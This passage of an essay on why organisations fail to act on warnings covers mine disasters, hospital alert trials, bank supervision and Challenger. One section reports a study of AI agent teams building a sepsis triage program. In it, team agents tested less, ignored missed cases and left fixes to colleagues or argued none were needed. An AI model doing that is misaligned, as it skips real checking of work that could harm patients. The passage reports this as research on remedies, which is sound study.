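Later evidence from real streets is more encouraging. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* describes a study by Philpot and colleagues of security-camera footage of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, and the presence of others could make people more likely to intervene.

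These findings are compatible with the 1968 results because the cameras recorded whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. People on a street can also see the danger and one another. The mine officials at Moura smelled tar on different shifts and did not all hear of each other's reports, so their situation was more like that of the students in separate rooms.

### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

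In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy on AI agents instead of people. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

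No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Each program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught.

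In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. Every agent in a run used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

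To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real patient records, whether any had noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents left the repair to a colleague or argued that nothing needed repairing. It had to support each finding with a word-for-word quotation. Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

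They then tried various changes to the team. The table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, over an unchanged team. The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
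| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead did slightly more to close the gap than replacing the team with a single agent. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had the authority to change any file, including other coders' work. Two alternatives closed the gap less reliably: telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw, and requiring coders to escalate their concerns to the project manager. The first alternative gave all eight coders much the same duty and freedom as the lead, so its weaker results suggest that giving the job to one agent matters.

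The effect of appointing a safety lead varied a great deal. It raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and not at all with Opus 4.1. On the news task, the average gain was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Failure to check explained much less of the teams' shortfall on that task, which may be why appointing someone to check did so little. The written specification worked differently. It did not lead agents to test more on the sepsis task, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own part of the work.

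In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, an AI judge scored a team with an independent ethics lead higher for ethics than a single agent.

The researchers assigned the team set-ups at random, so the safety lead's effect on the sepsis task is real for these models. Their explanation of the effect is less certain, because they did not assign testing or fixing at random, and the model that read the transcripts had each run's final score. They used only Claude models. AI coders also don't risk losing a bonus or angering a boss, so the study cannot show whether a safety lead would resist the kind of production pressure that kept Grosvenor's managers cutting coal.

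### Plans in the form "if X happens, I will do Y"

Psychologists call a preset action that people adopt for themselves an implementation intention. For example, someone with the goal of exercising more might decide, "If I get home before six, I will go for a run." This plan settles when to act, so the person does not have to decide again each evening.

Experiments typically compare people who have made such a plan with people who have only the goal. Researchers express the difference as an effect size:

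d = (average result with a plan − average result without one) ÷ standard deviation

The 2006 meta-analysis *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* combined 94 tests, with over 8,000 participants. It found that people with a plan did better than those without one by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one.

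Newer estimates are smaller. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist reports an overall average of 0.36 and an average of 0.27 for changes in behaviour, which puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of people without a plan. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and one method of correcting for this reduced the overall estimate to 0.15, which puts the average planner ahead of about 56%. Planning still helps at that level and takes little effort, but the benefit is much smaller than the 2006 figure suggests.

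It is unclear how far this applies to organisations. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) makes clear that the research is about people pursuing their own goals. The person who makes the plan also wants the result, notices the cue and takes the action. In a mine or a bank, one person may write the trigger, another read the instrument and a third have the authority to stop work. The plan is supposed to work by linking a cue to a response in someone's mind, and a table of triggers cannot create that link for a supervisor who has not read it.

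Motivation is another difference. In their review, Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among people who strongly wanted to reach the goal. A manager with a production target may not want to carry out the preset action at all, and can often raise the trigger level, as Cliff saw mines do. Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans. This gives some support to drills, although the rehearsals in the review are not the same as an emergency exercise with dozens of staff.

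### Written criteria for calling an emergency team

Hospitals provide the largest trials of written triggers. Patients on ordinary wards often show abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure for hours before their hearts stop. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team that ward staff are meant to call when a patient meets set criteria.

In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to carry on as before. The trial ran for six months, after four months of preparation and training. The criteria for calling the team included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute and a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient.

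*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reported 8.7 calls to emergency teams per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new system, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without it. Patients did not clearly benefit. The main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, occurred 5.31 times per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.86 times without it, a 9% difference that could easily be due to chance.

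One likely reason is that staff often did not call. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. That figure may understate how well the system worked, since it leaves out patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care. But missed calls limit what any trigger can achieve. If staff call for 30% of the patients who need the team, and the team saves half of those, the system prevents only 15% of the harm.

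Late readings are also a problem. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) gives a median of six hours between the first signs of deterioration and a cardiac arrest, and notes that wards are unlikely to check vital signs more than five times a day. Five evenly spaced checks are 4.8 hours apart, so if the signs appear just after one check, the next leaves only 1.2 of the six hours to call the team and treat the patient. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies of how ward staff recognise and report deterioration, found that staff sometimes had not recorded the vital signs at all.

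### Later hospital reviews

Reviews since MERIT disagree, largely because they rely on different kinds of study. Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies, most of which compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) also relied mostly on before-and-after comparisons in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, which examined a British scoring system that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. *Failure To Rescue*, a rapid review for the US government health agency AHRQ, found no eligible randomised trials. By contrast, Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* based its conclusions on randomised trials, and *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials.

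| Review | Main evidence | Effect on hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Maharaj and colleagues | 29 studies, 24 of them before-and-after studies without a control group | 13% lower risk among adults |
| Scott and colleagues | 20 studies, 17 of them uncontrolled before-and-after studies | 21% lower odds, with low certainty |
| AHRQ | Earlier reviews and non-randomised US studies | Possibly a large reduction, but weak evidence |
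| Cochrane | Four randomised trials with 455,226 patients | Little or no difference, with low certainty |
| Yin and colleagues | 28 randomised trials, six of them in the analysis of deaths | No clear effect, with very low confidence |

MERIT gives a reason to distrust before-and-after studies. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across both groups of hospitals combined, so anyone who had studied only the hospitals with new teams could have credited the teams with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere. But the randomised trials do not rule out a benefit from triggers. For automatic alerts based on fixed rules, the estimate in Yin and colleagues is compatible with effects ranging from a 65% fall in the odds of death to more than a doubling.

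One large trial did find fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days with an automatic sepsis alert than without it. According to NEJM, researchers introduced the alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia at different times, in random order. When a patient met at least two of three criteria, the system notified that patient's own nurse and physician, who had to acknowledge the alert. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients with an alert were more likely to receive a blood test for lactate, which can indicate sepsis, and an order for intravenous fluid.

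The Saudi system automatically sent the warning to the people already responsible for the patient, so it did not depend on a busy nurse noticing that the patient had met the criteria and deciding to call someone. This could explain why it did better than MERIT, but the two trials also differed in illness, country and treatment, and neither tested automatic delivery separately.

### Cash released by a flood forecast

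An owner with a clear trigger may still have no money to act with. In Bangladesh in 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund agreed in advance to release money if forecasts for the Jamuna river passed a threshold. The forecasts passed it that July, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to more than 23,000 households by mobile phone before the flood peaked.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar flood-affected households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children in recipient households were eating more, and their households had lost fewer assets and done less high-cost borrowing.

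The recipients were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Households also reported these results themselves. The main comparison was between cash and no cash, so it cannot separate the benefit of paying before the flood from the benefit of receiving $53 at any time. The study does show that an organisation can settle the trigger, the sum and the method of payment in advance and then deliver the money while a flood is developing, which many of the plans in earlier sections never achieved.

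### Which parts of a plan researchers have tested

The evidence is uneven across the parts of a plan. "None" in the table means that none of these studies tested that part separately.

| Part of the plan | Best controlled evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner with authority to act | Randomised tests on AI teams | Large gain on one task, no clear gain on another |
| Written trigger | Randomised hospital trials | More calls for help, no clear effect on deaths |
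| Automatic alert to the person responsible | One randomised trial of sepsis alerts | Fewer deaths |
| Preset action | Experiments on individuals' own goals | Small to moderate benefit |
| Money agreed in advance | Non-randomised comparison in Bangladesh | Less hunger and less costly borrowing |
| Deputy, default action, limits on who may change a trigger, closing findings | None | Support comes from inquiries and audits |

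The evidence for naming an individual manager still comes mainly from inquiries. The British regulator's evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime had no comparison group outside the regime, and AI agents are an imperfect substitute for executives. Nuclear drill scores measure how trained staff perform with an emergency table, but not without one.

MERIT's results make a default action look more valuable, though the trial did not test one. Hospital staff in the trial had criteria, training and a team on call, but did not call the team for most of the patients who met the criteria and went on to intensive care. A default would send the team after a set time unless a named doctor cancelled the call.

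Disasters are too rare to use as the outcome of a trial, but organisations can run randomised drills. A company could give half of its shift teams a response table with a default action and the other half the same table without one, then present both groups with ambiguous readings and time how long they take to act. The nuclear industry already scores its drills for speed and accuracy, so it could run this comparison at little extra cost.

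## Why the gap recurs, and what the remedies cost

Trials have tested only some parts of a plan, so most evidence about unused warnings comes from comparing cases. The table includes the release of Claude Opus 4 as a contrast, because Anthropic acted on its trigger before any known harm.

| Case | Was the hazard known? | Who was responsible | Trigger | What failed | Remedy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
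| Moura mine, 1994 | Yes, but managers thought the coal needed six months to heat up | Nobody, for withdrawing workers | No gas level that required withdrawal | Nobody combined the signs or decided whether the night shift should go down | Hazard management plans, including TARPs |
| Pike River mine, 2010 | Yes, from a methane report a day | A ventilation engineer, for gas monitoring | None for repeated reports | Mining continued | A separate safety regulator; guidance on TARPs |
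| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Suspected, from a 2008 estimate | Nobody with both the knowledge and the authority | None for new evidence | Managers postponed the decision without interim protection | Clear command for the person in charge on site |
| Grosvenor mine, 2020 | Yes, from 27 methane incidents | Mine managers | Methane limits, but no production limit | Managers investigated but did not cut less coal | More automation |
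| UK pandemic planning, 2020 | Influenza, yes; officials underrated coronaviruses | The health department | None that required a decision | Exercise findings stayed open; ministers decided late | Joint leadership with the Cabinet Office; a public dashboard |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Yes, from 31 open findings | Supervisors in San Francisco and Washington | Capital ratios; a deficient rating | Capital fell too late; enforcement had no deadline | Standards that narrow what counts as a finding |
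| Valencia flood, 2024 | Yes, from a red warning that morning | The regional emergencies minister, working through a committee | River-flow notices that did not require a phone alert | The alert went out 88 minutes after the decisive email | National minimum standards for flood plans |
| Eaton Fire, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No deadline after a recommendation to evacuate | The order took more than three hours | Two outside reviews |
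| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Suspected | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Inability to rule out a dangerous level of ability | Nothing known; stronger safeguards came with the release | Not applicable |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Yes, from three warnings | On-call staff with unclear authority | Alerts that did not require escalation | Tests continued, then restarted | A pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that an alert is false |
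| Medicare portal, 2026 | Only afterwards | Nobody clearly named to tell the victim | No deadline for telling the victim | OpenAI spent 29 days checking facts | A planned legal duty to report |

The remedy often has little to do with what failed. TEPCO's main failure came in the years before the tsunami, but its reform concerned who gives orders during an accident. SVB's supervisors were slow to enforce their findings, but the new standards limit which findings examiners may make.

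Claims Journal's *Anglo American Exposed Coal Miners to Excessive Risk, Inquiry Finds* (2021) reports that Grosvenor's owner, Anglo American, instead sped up plans for automation and remote working to take people out of high-risk areas. A mine can still produce more gas than it can drain, but no one has to decide when to withdraw workers from the coal face if none are there.

### Where each plan broke down

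At Moura nobody was responsible for deciding whether to keep the night shift out, and in Los Angeles County it was unclear who could order an evacuation. Valencia had too many candidates for the job of interpreting the ravine's flow, and the regional technicians and the river authority each expected the other to do it. SVB's supervisors in San Francisco and Washington similarly waited for one another's agreement. The result for people in danger is the same, but having several candidates is harder to fix than having none, because a manager has to take the job away from all but one of them instead of just appointing someone.

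Pike River and Fukushima had no trigger for the kind of warning they received, which was a series of methane reports at the mine and a piece of research at the power station. SVB had a trigger on the wrong measure, since its reported capital left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. Grosvenor's sensors measured methane near the coal face, but the underlying problem was that the mine cut more coal than its gas drainage could support.

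Staff at North Goonyella, a Queensland mine that caught fire in September 2018, may also have watched the wrong thing. According to Mining Monthly's *Inspectorate releases preliminary findings on North Goonyella fire*, inspectors found evidence that staff focused on methane when they ran the gas drainage. Meanwhile, poorly sealed boreholes had let in oxygen, which feeds spontaneous combustion.

In other cases a trigger worked and people still did not act. SVB's deficient rating in August 2022 warranted enforcement, and OpenAI's alert of 27 June reached staff who advised against stopping the test. Findings can also go unresolved for years, as they did at SVB and after Exercise Cygnus. At North Goonyella, key staff had apparently not reviewed or countersigned some reports on ventilation and gas alarms, although the mine's own system required it.

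Most of the cases involve more than one of these failures. Moura and Pike River lacked basic parts of a plan. Grosvenor, SVB's supervisors and OpenAI had instruments, trained staff and written procedures, but failed at a later step. A few well-known disasters can't establish a trend, but an organisation that already has a named owner and a written table would probably gain little from adding another of either.

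### Turner: warnings that build up unnoticed

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, worked from the reports of public inquiries. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing. Some final incident then exposes them all at once. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists his reasons why people miss such events:

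- They hold rigid beliefs, ignore outsiders' complaints, or concentrate on a "decoy", a problem that hides a bigger one.
- The information is scattered or hard to interpret.
- The precautions are out of date, so nobody notices when someone breaks them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it grows.

Moura fits this closely, because reports of tar smells were scattered and managers were wrong about how slowly the coal would heat up. The table also includes cases of decoys, where emergency staff in Valencia were worried about a failing dam on another river and British planners concentrated on influenza.

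But Turner's incubation period covers only events that people failed to notice or misunderstood. He thought an incident caused solely by a poor response to a recognised warning was more likely to count as an accident. That excludes many of the cases in the table. Grosvenor's managers wrote to each other that the gas was close to unmanageable, TEPCO's engineers understood their estimate and planned defences, and SVB's supervisors had written the findings themselves. Circulating the information more widely would not have given any of them a deadline for acting.

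Turner observed that powerful organisations can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary. TEPCO's managers did this at Fukushima when they kept the old design height against their own specialists' advice.

### Vaughan: deviations that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Damage to the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, caused the accident. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules. She found instead that NASA had consistently followed its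 own decision-making process.

Vaughan's explanation, the "normalization of deviance", is that people gradually come to accept a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet. *System Effects* describes three patterns that made this easy at NASA. Sometimes a flight with seal damage was followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Other damage seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like part of how the shuttle worked. Four levels of review did not correct the mistake, because senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' analysis.

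Pike River fits the theory best, because its manager described methane as more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. SVB had breached its interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, and miners at Moura normally kept working during the period when a sealed panel could explode. The theory explains less about Valencia, where people had only a single afternoon and no time to get used to the danger, or about TEPCO's engineers, who never came to see a 15.7-metre tsunami as acceptable.

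A trigger that counts warnings directly addresses this problem, because the count rises with each methane report even if people worry less about the twentieth than about the first.

Challenger also resembles several other cases in that stopping required proof of danger. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe, so it went ahead. TEPCO, SVB's supervisors and OpenAI's on-call staff likewise carried on while they lacked proof of danger. Under a default action such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, continuing requires proof of safety instead.

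NASA's remedies after the Challenger accident weakened over time. The managers responsible moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA began recording every anomaly, brought astronauts into management and created a new safety office. But the office had no direct authority over safety staff at the space centres, who were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. Budget cuts later reduced the number of safety staff and shifted more safety work to contractors.

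In 2003 insulating foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended further changes to management and warned that people inside NASA would resist them. NASA then asked contractors for data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. Vaughan pointed out that this repeated the deadline pressure the investigators had criticised.

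### Clarke: plans written to reassure

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. At least five contingency plans covered the area. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), the American sociologist Lee Clarke asked whether the plans could have worked at all. Clarke concentrated on the plan of Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which had to respond first.

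Alyeska's scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons assumed light winds, low waves, perfect communications and floating barriers, called booms, at the ship within five hours. In the actual spill, the equipment barge was out of service, its boom was ashore, and responders took about 35 hours to get a boom around the ship. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had stopped the work.

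Clarke argues that greed alone is not a sufficient explanation, because the state's regulators had insisted on a large-spill scenario and then approved the plan. In his later book *Mission Improbable*, he called such plans "fantasy documents" that promise control over events nobody can control and persuade the public that a dangerous activity is safe.

Clarke's argument fits fewer of the cases than one might expect, because keeping miners out, sending a phone alert and stopping a software test were all easy to do. It applies better to Britain's contact tracing, which infections quickly overwhelmed, and to the highest levels of AI safety frameworks, where the necessary safeguards may not exist. Planners can check for this problem by comparing what an action needs with what is in stock. Alyeska's plan would have failed that check, because the company had less than 1% of the dispersant it needed.

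Many critics of the response thought the organisations involved were badly coordinated. Clarke argued that the trouble was closer to too much organisation than too little, although he warned against overstating this. Organisations rely on routines, which work well for everyday tasks and badly for a rare disaster. Local fishers asked Exxon and then the state to protect an important salmon hatchery, and neither did. The fishers bought their own boom, some of it from Japan and Europe, and saved the hatchery.

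Guillén (2001), reviewing *Mission Improbable*, complained that Clarke never settled whether fantasy documents do nothing or add to the danger. Guillén suspected that they add to it, because people who believe in a plan become less vigilant. He also noted that the book describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so Clarke's argument is no reason to give up planning.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

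All these explanations rely heavily on investigations by people who already knew the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Students read short descriptions of events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance on average. Those told that the Gurkhas had won, when in fact they had lost, gave it 38%. Across 24 comparisons, learning of an outcome always raised its estimated probability and roughly doubled the odds. Students were largely unaware of the effect.

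Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, note that victims' lawyers always find a "smoking gun", a warning that someone did not fully heed. Inquiries can reason similarly. *The Westray Story*, the Westray Inquiry's report on a Nova Scotia mine disaster, called the disaster "predictable and, therefore, preventable".

The American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that inquiries also miss the organisations that had the same weakness and came to no harm. If three mines in an industry of 400 exploded, and two of the three had no trigger for withdrawing workers, an inquiry into the explosions would miss any of the other 397 that also lacked one.

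| Mines without a trigger | Explosions among them | Explosions among mines with a trigger | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | Triggers help |
| 300 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | Triggers don't help |

The three inquiries would find exactly the same things in both situations. Investigators can reduce the problem by examining near misses elsewhere. Queensland's Board of Inquiry considered 40 methane incidents at four mines, 13 of them outside Grosvenor, according to *Production over safety?* (2021), a summary by the law firm McCullough Robertson. That sample still leaves out mines that had no incidents.

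Hindsight distorts judgements of people more than judgements of plans. Henriksen and Kaplan (2003), in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigators who start from the outcome may miss why an action made sense at the time. But checking whether SVB's supervisors had a deadline for enforcement does not require knowing that the bank failed.

The objection has more force against new triggers. A rule that closes a mine after three explosive readings in a week is easy to propose if you know that Pike River exploded. Anyone who proposes such a rule should also work out how often it would have closed safe mines. Successful remedies are also hard to count. Vaughan notes that after Columbia, people could see what NASA's earlier reforms had failed to prevent, but not the mistakes the reforms had prevented.

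### Blame and silence

People may hide bad news if they expect punishment for it. The Grosvenor inquiry had planned to start its public hearings on the mine in September 2020. It postponed them partly because witnesses did not want to incriminate themselves, according to Mining Monthly's *Qld board of inquiry hearings into Grosvenor exceedances delayed*. The regulator's report was also late.

Blaming people can also take the place of fixing the system. Dekker observes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that after a disaster people seem more willing to replace the individuals involved than to change their beliefs about the system. NASA replaced managers after Challenger, and their successors accepted the foam damage.

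These are good arguments against choosing someone to blame afterwards, but weaker ones against naming an owner beforehand, provided that the owner has the authority and money to act. An owner without them is likely to be blamed for failures they could not prevent. A written trigger can even protect a supervisor who stops production for a false alarm, because the supervisor can point to the rule that required it. Regulators can help by punishing failures to report or to carry out a preset action more severely than honest mistakes of judgement. The Australian review's proposal to protect companies that promptly disclose incidents follows the same reasoning, although it could let a careless company off lightly.

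### Triggers that people game, neglect or hide behind

Managers at SVB and at some of the mines Cliff described loosened their own limits when the readings got worse. Staff can also leave the trigger alone and classify the warning as unimportant. Marcus and Nichols report that before the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an internal examination found 50 defects, all labelled "minor".

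Organisations can make this harder by requiring someone with no production target to approve any change, and by following Cliff's advice to review triggers only in normal conditions. Under Cliff's rule, however, a trigger that really is wrong will keep causing false alarms until conditions settle. An expiry date on each trigger would force a review before the trigger became badly outdated.

The worry about judgement is harder to dismiss. Vaughan found that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. After foam struck Columbia, managers stuck to an unsuitable procedure, and investigators recommended training managers to improvise. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that many warnings also fall below or outside an organisation's formal limits.

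A trigger should therefore set the latest point at which someone must act, and leave people free to act sooner. Acting sooner worked at North Goonyella, where the mine withdrew everyone underground on 1 September 2018 as a precaution because methane was rising. International Coal News reported that the readings reached the spontaneous combustion triggers only in the hours that followed, when the workers were already out. People still have to use judgement below the trigger, because acting on every weak signal would be too disruptive.

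### Drills, night shifts and lost production

Keeping one post staffed at all times takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, and each employee is away for part of the year. If each employee costs $120,000 a year, the post costs $600,000 a year. By the cost-loss rule used for floods, a post that could prevent $60 million in losses is worth having if the chance of needing it in any year is above 1%. These figures are illustrative, and a small organisation might not be able to afford the post even if the expected savings exceed the cost.

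Spending on preparedness is easy to cut after several quiet years. Alyeska once had a team whose only job was to prepare for and respond to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. British officials moved pandemic staff to Brexit planning. One protection is to keep managers who have a schedule to meet from controlling the money. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's headquarters to directly fund an independent technical authority that had no responsibility for schedules or costs.

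Some improvements cost very little. Services Australia, for example, could have sent its vulnerability reports to the security centre it already had. A default action can also work without extra staff, although the action itself may be expensive. Mining Monthly's *Moranbah North evacuation spurs calls for broadening of coal mining inquiry* reports that high gas and heating led Moranbah North, another Queensland mine, to withdraw its workforce, and that the mine then stayed closed to workers. Managers who expect a closure like that have a strong incentive to doubt the reading that would trigger it.

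### Why one plan will not suit every hazard

A flood or power failure forces a decision within hours or minutes, so a plan must specify in advance who makes it. The American nuclear rules do this well. Slow hazards rarely force a decision on any particular day, so TEPCO could always wait for another study, and SVB's supervisors could always wait for another examination. For these hazards, a calendar date may be a better trigger for action than an instrument reading.

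How well people understand the hazard also matters. Engineers know the concentration at which methane explodes, so they can set a trigger below it. With a new hazard, planners tend to borrow from a familiar one. Guillén describes how electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters, and Britain's influenza strategy was borrowed in a similar way. Nobody knows which test score makes an AI model dangerous. Anthropic dealt with this through its "cannot rule out" rule, which made uncertainty itself the trigger, but such a rule becomes very burdensome if the uncertainty never goes away.

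American nuclear stations and banks cannot change the deadlines they face, whereas AI companies can still rewrite much of their own frameworks. Outside enforcement has weaknesses too. Pike River's inspector never heard about the methane spikes in October, and Alaska's regulators approved a plan that could not work. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that engineers had already classed as serious. Companies can also change their own rules quickly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was in use within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, while Australia's legislation is not due until 2027.

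### Questions to ask about a plan

1. Does everyone on duty know who must act, and who takes over if that person is away? In Los Angeles County authority was unclear, and western Altadena's evacuation order came about nine hours after the Eaton Fire started.
2. Can that person act without permission? SVB's supervisors needed approval from Washington for enforcement, and their memorandum was still a draft after seven months.
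3. Is there a trigger for a series of small warnings? Pike River's workers made 48 methane reports in 48 days, and mining continued.
4. Does the trigger measure something that gets worse early enough to leave time for the action? SVB's reported capital still looked healthy at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed.
5. If people cannot agree, does a safe action happen anyway? Officials in Valencia argued over the wording of an alert while the flood was killing people.
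6. Does every postponement have an end date and some protection in the meantime? TEPCO's managers asked for a study in 2008 and left Fukushima Daiichi as it was.
7. Are the people and supplies for the action ready today? Alaska had less than 1% of the dispersant it needed for the Exxon Valdez spill.
8. Does changing a trigger require approval from someone with no production target? Some of the mines Cliff knew held a meeting and raised the evacuation level when they should have been preparing to leave.
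9. Does someone outside the team check that a weakness has gone? By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, and the public had no way to follow their progress.
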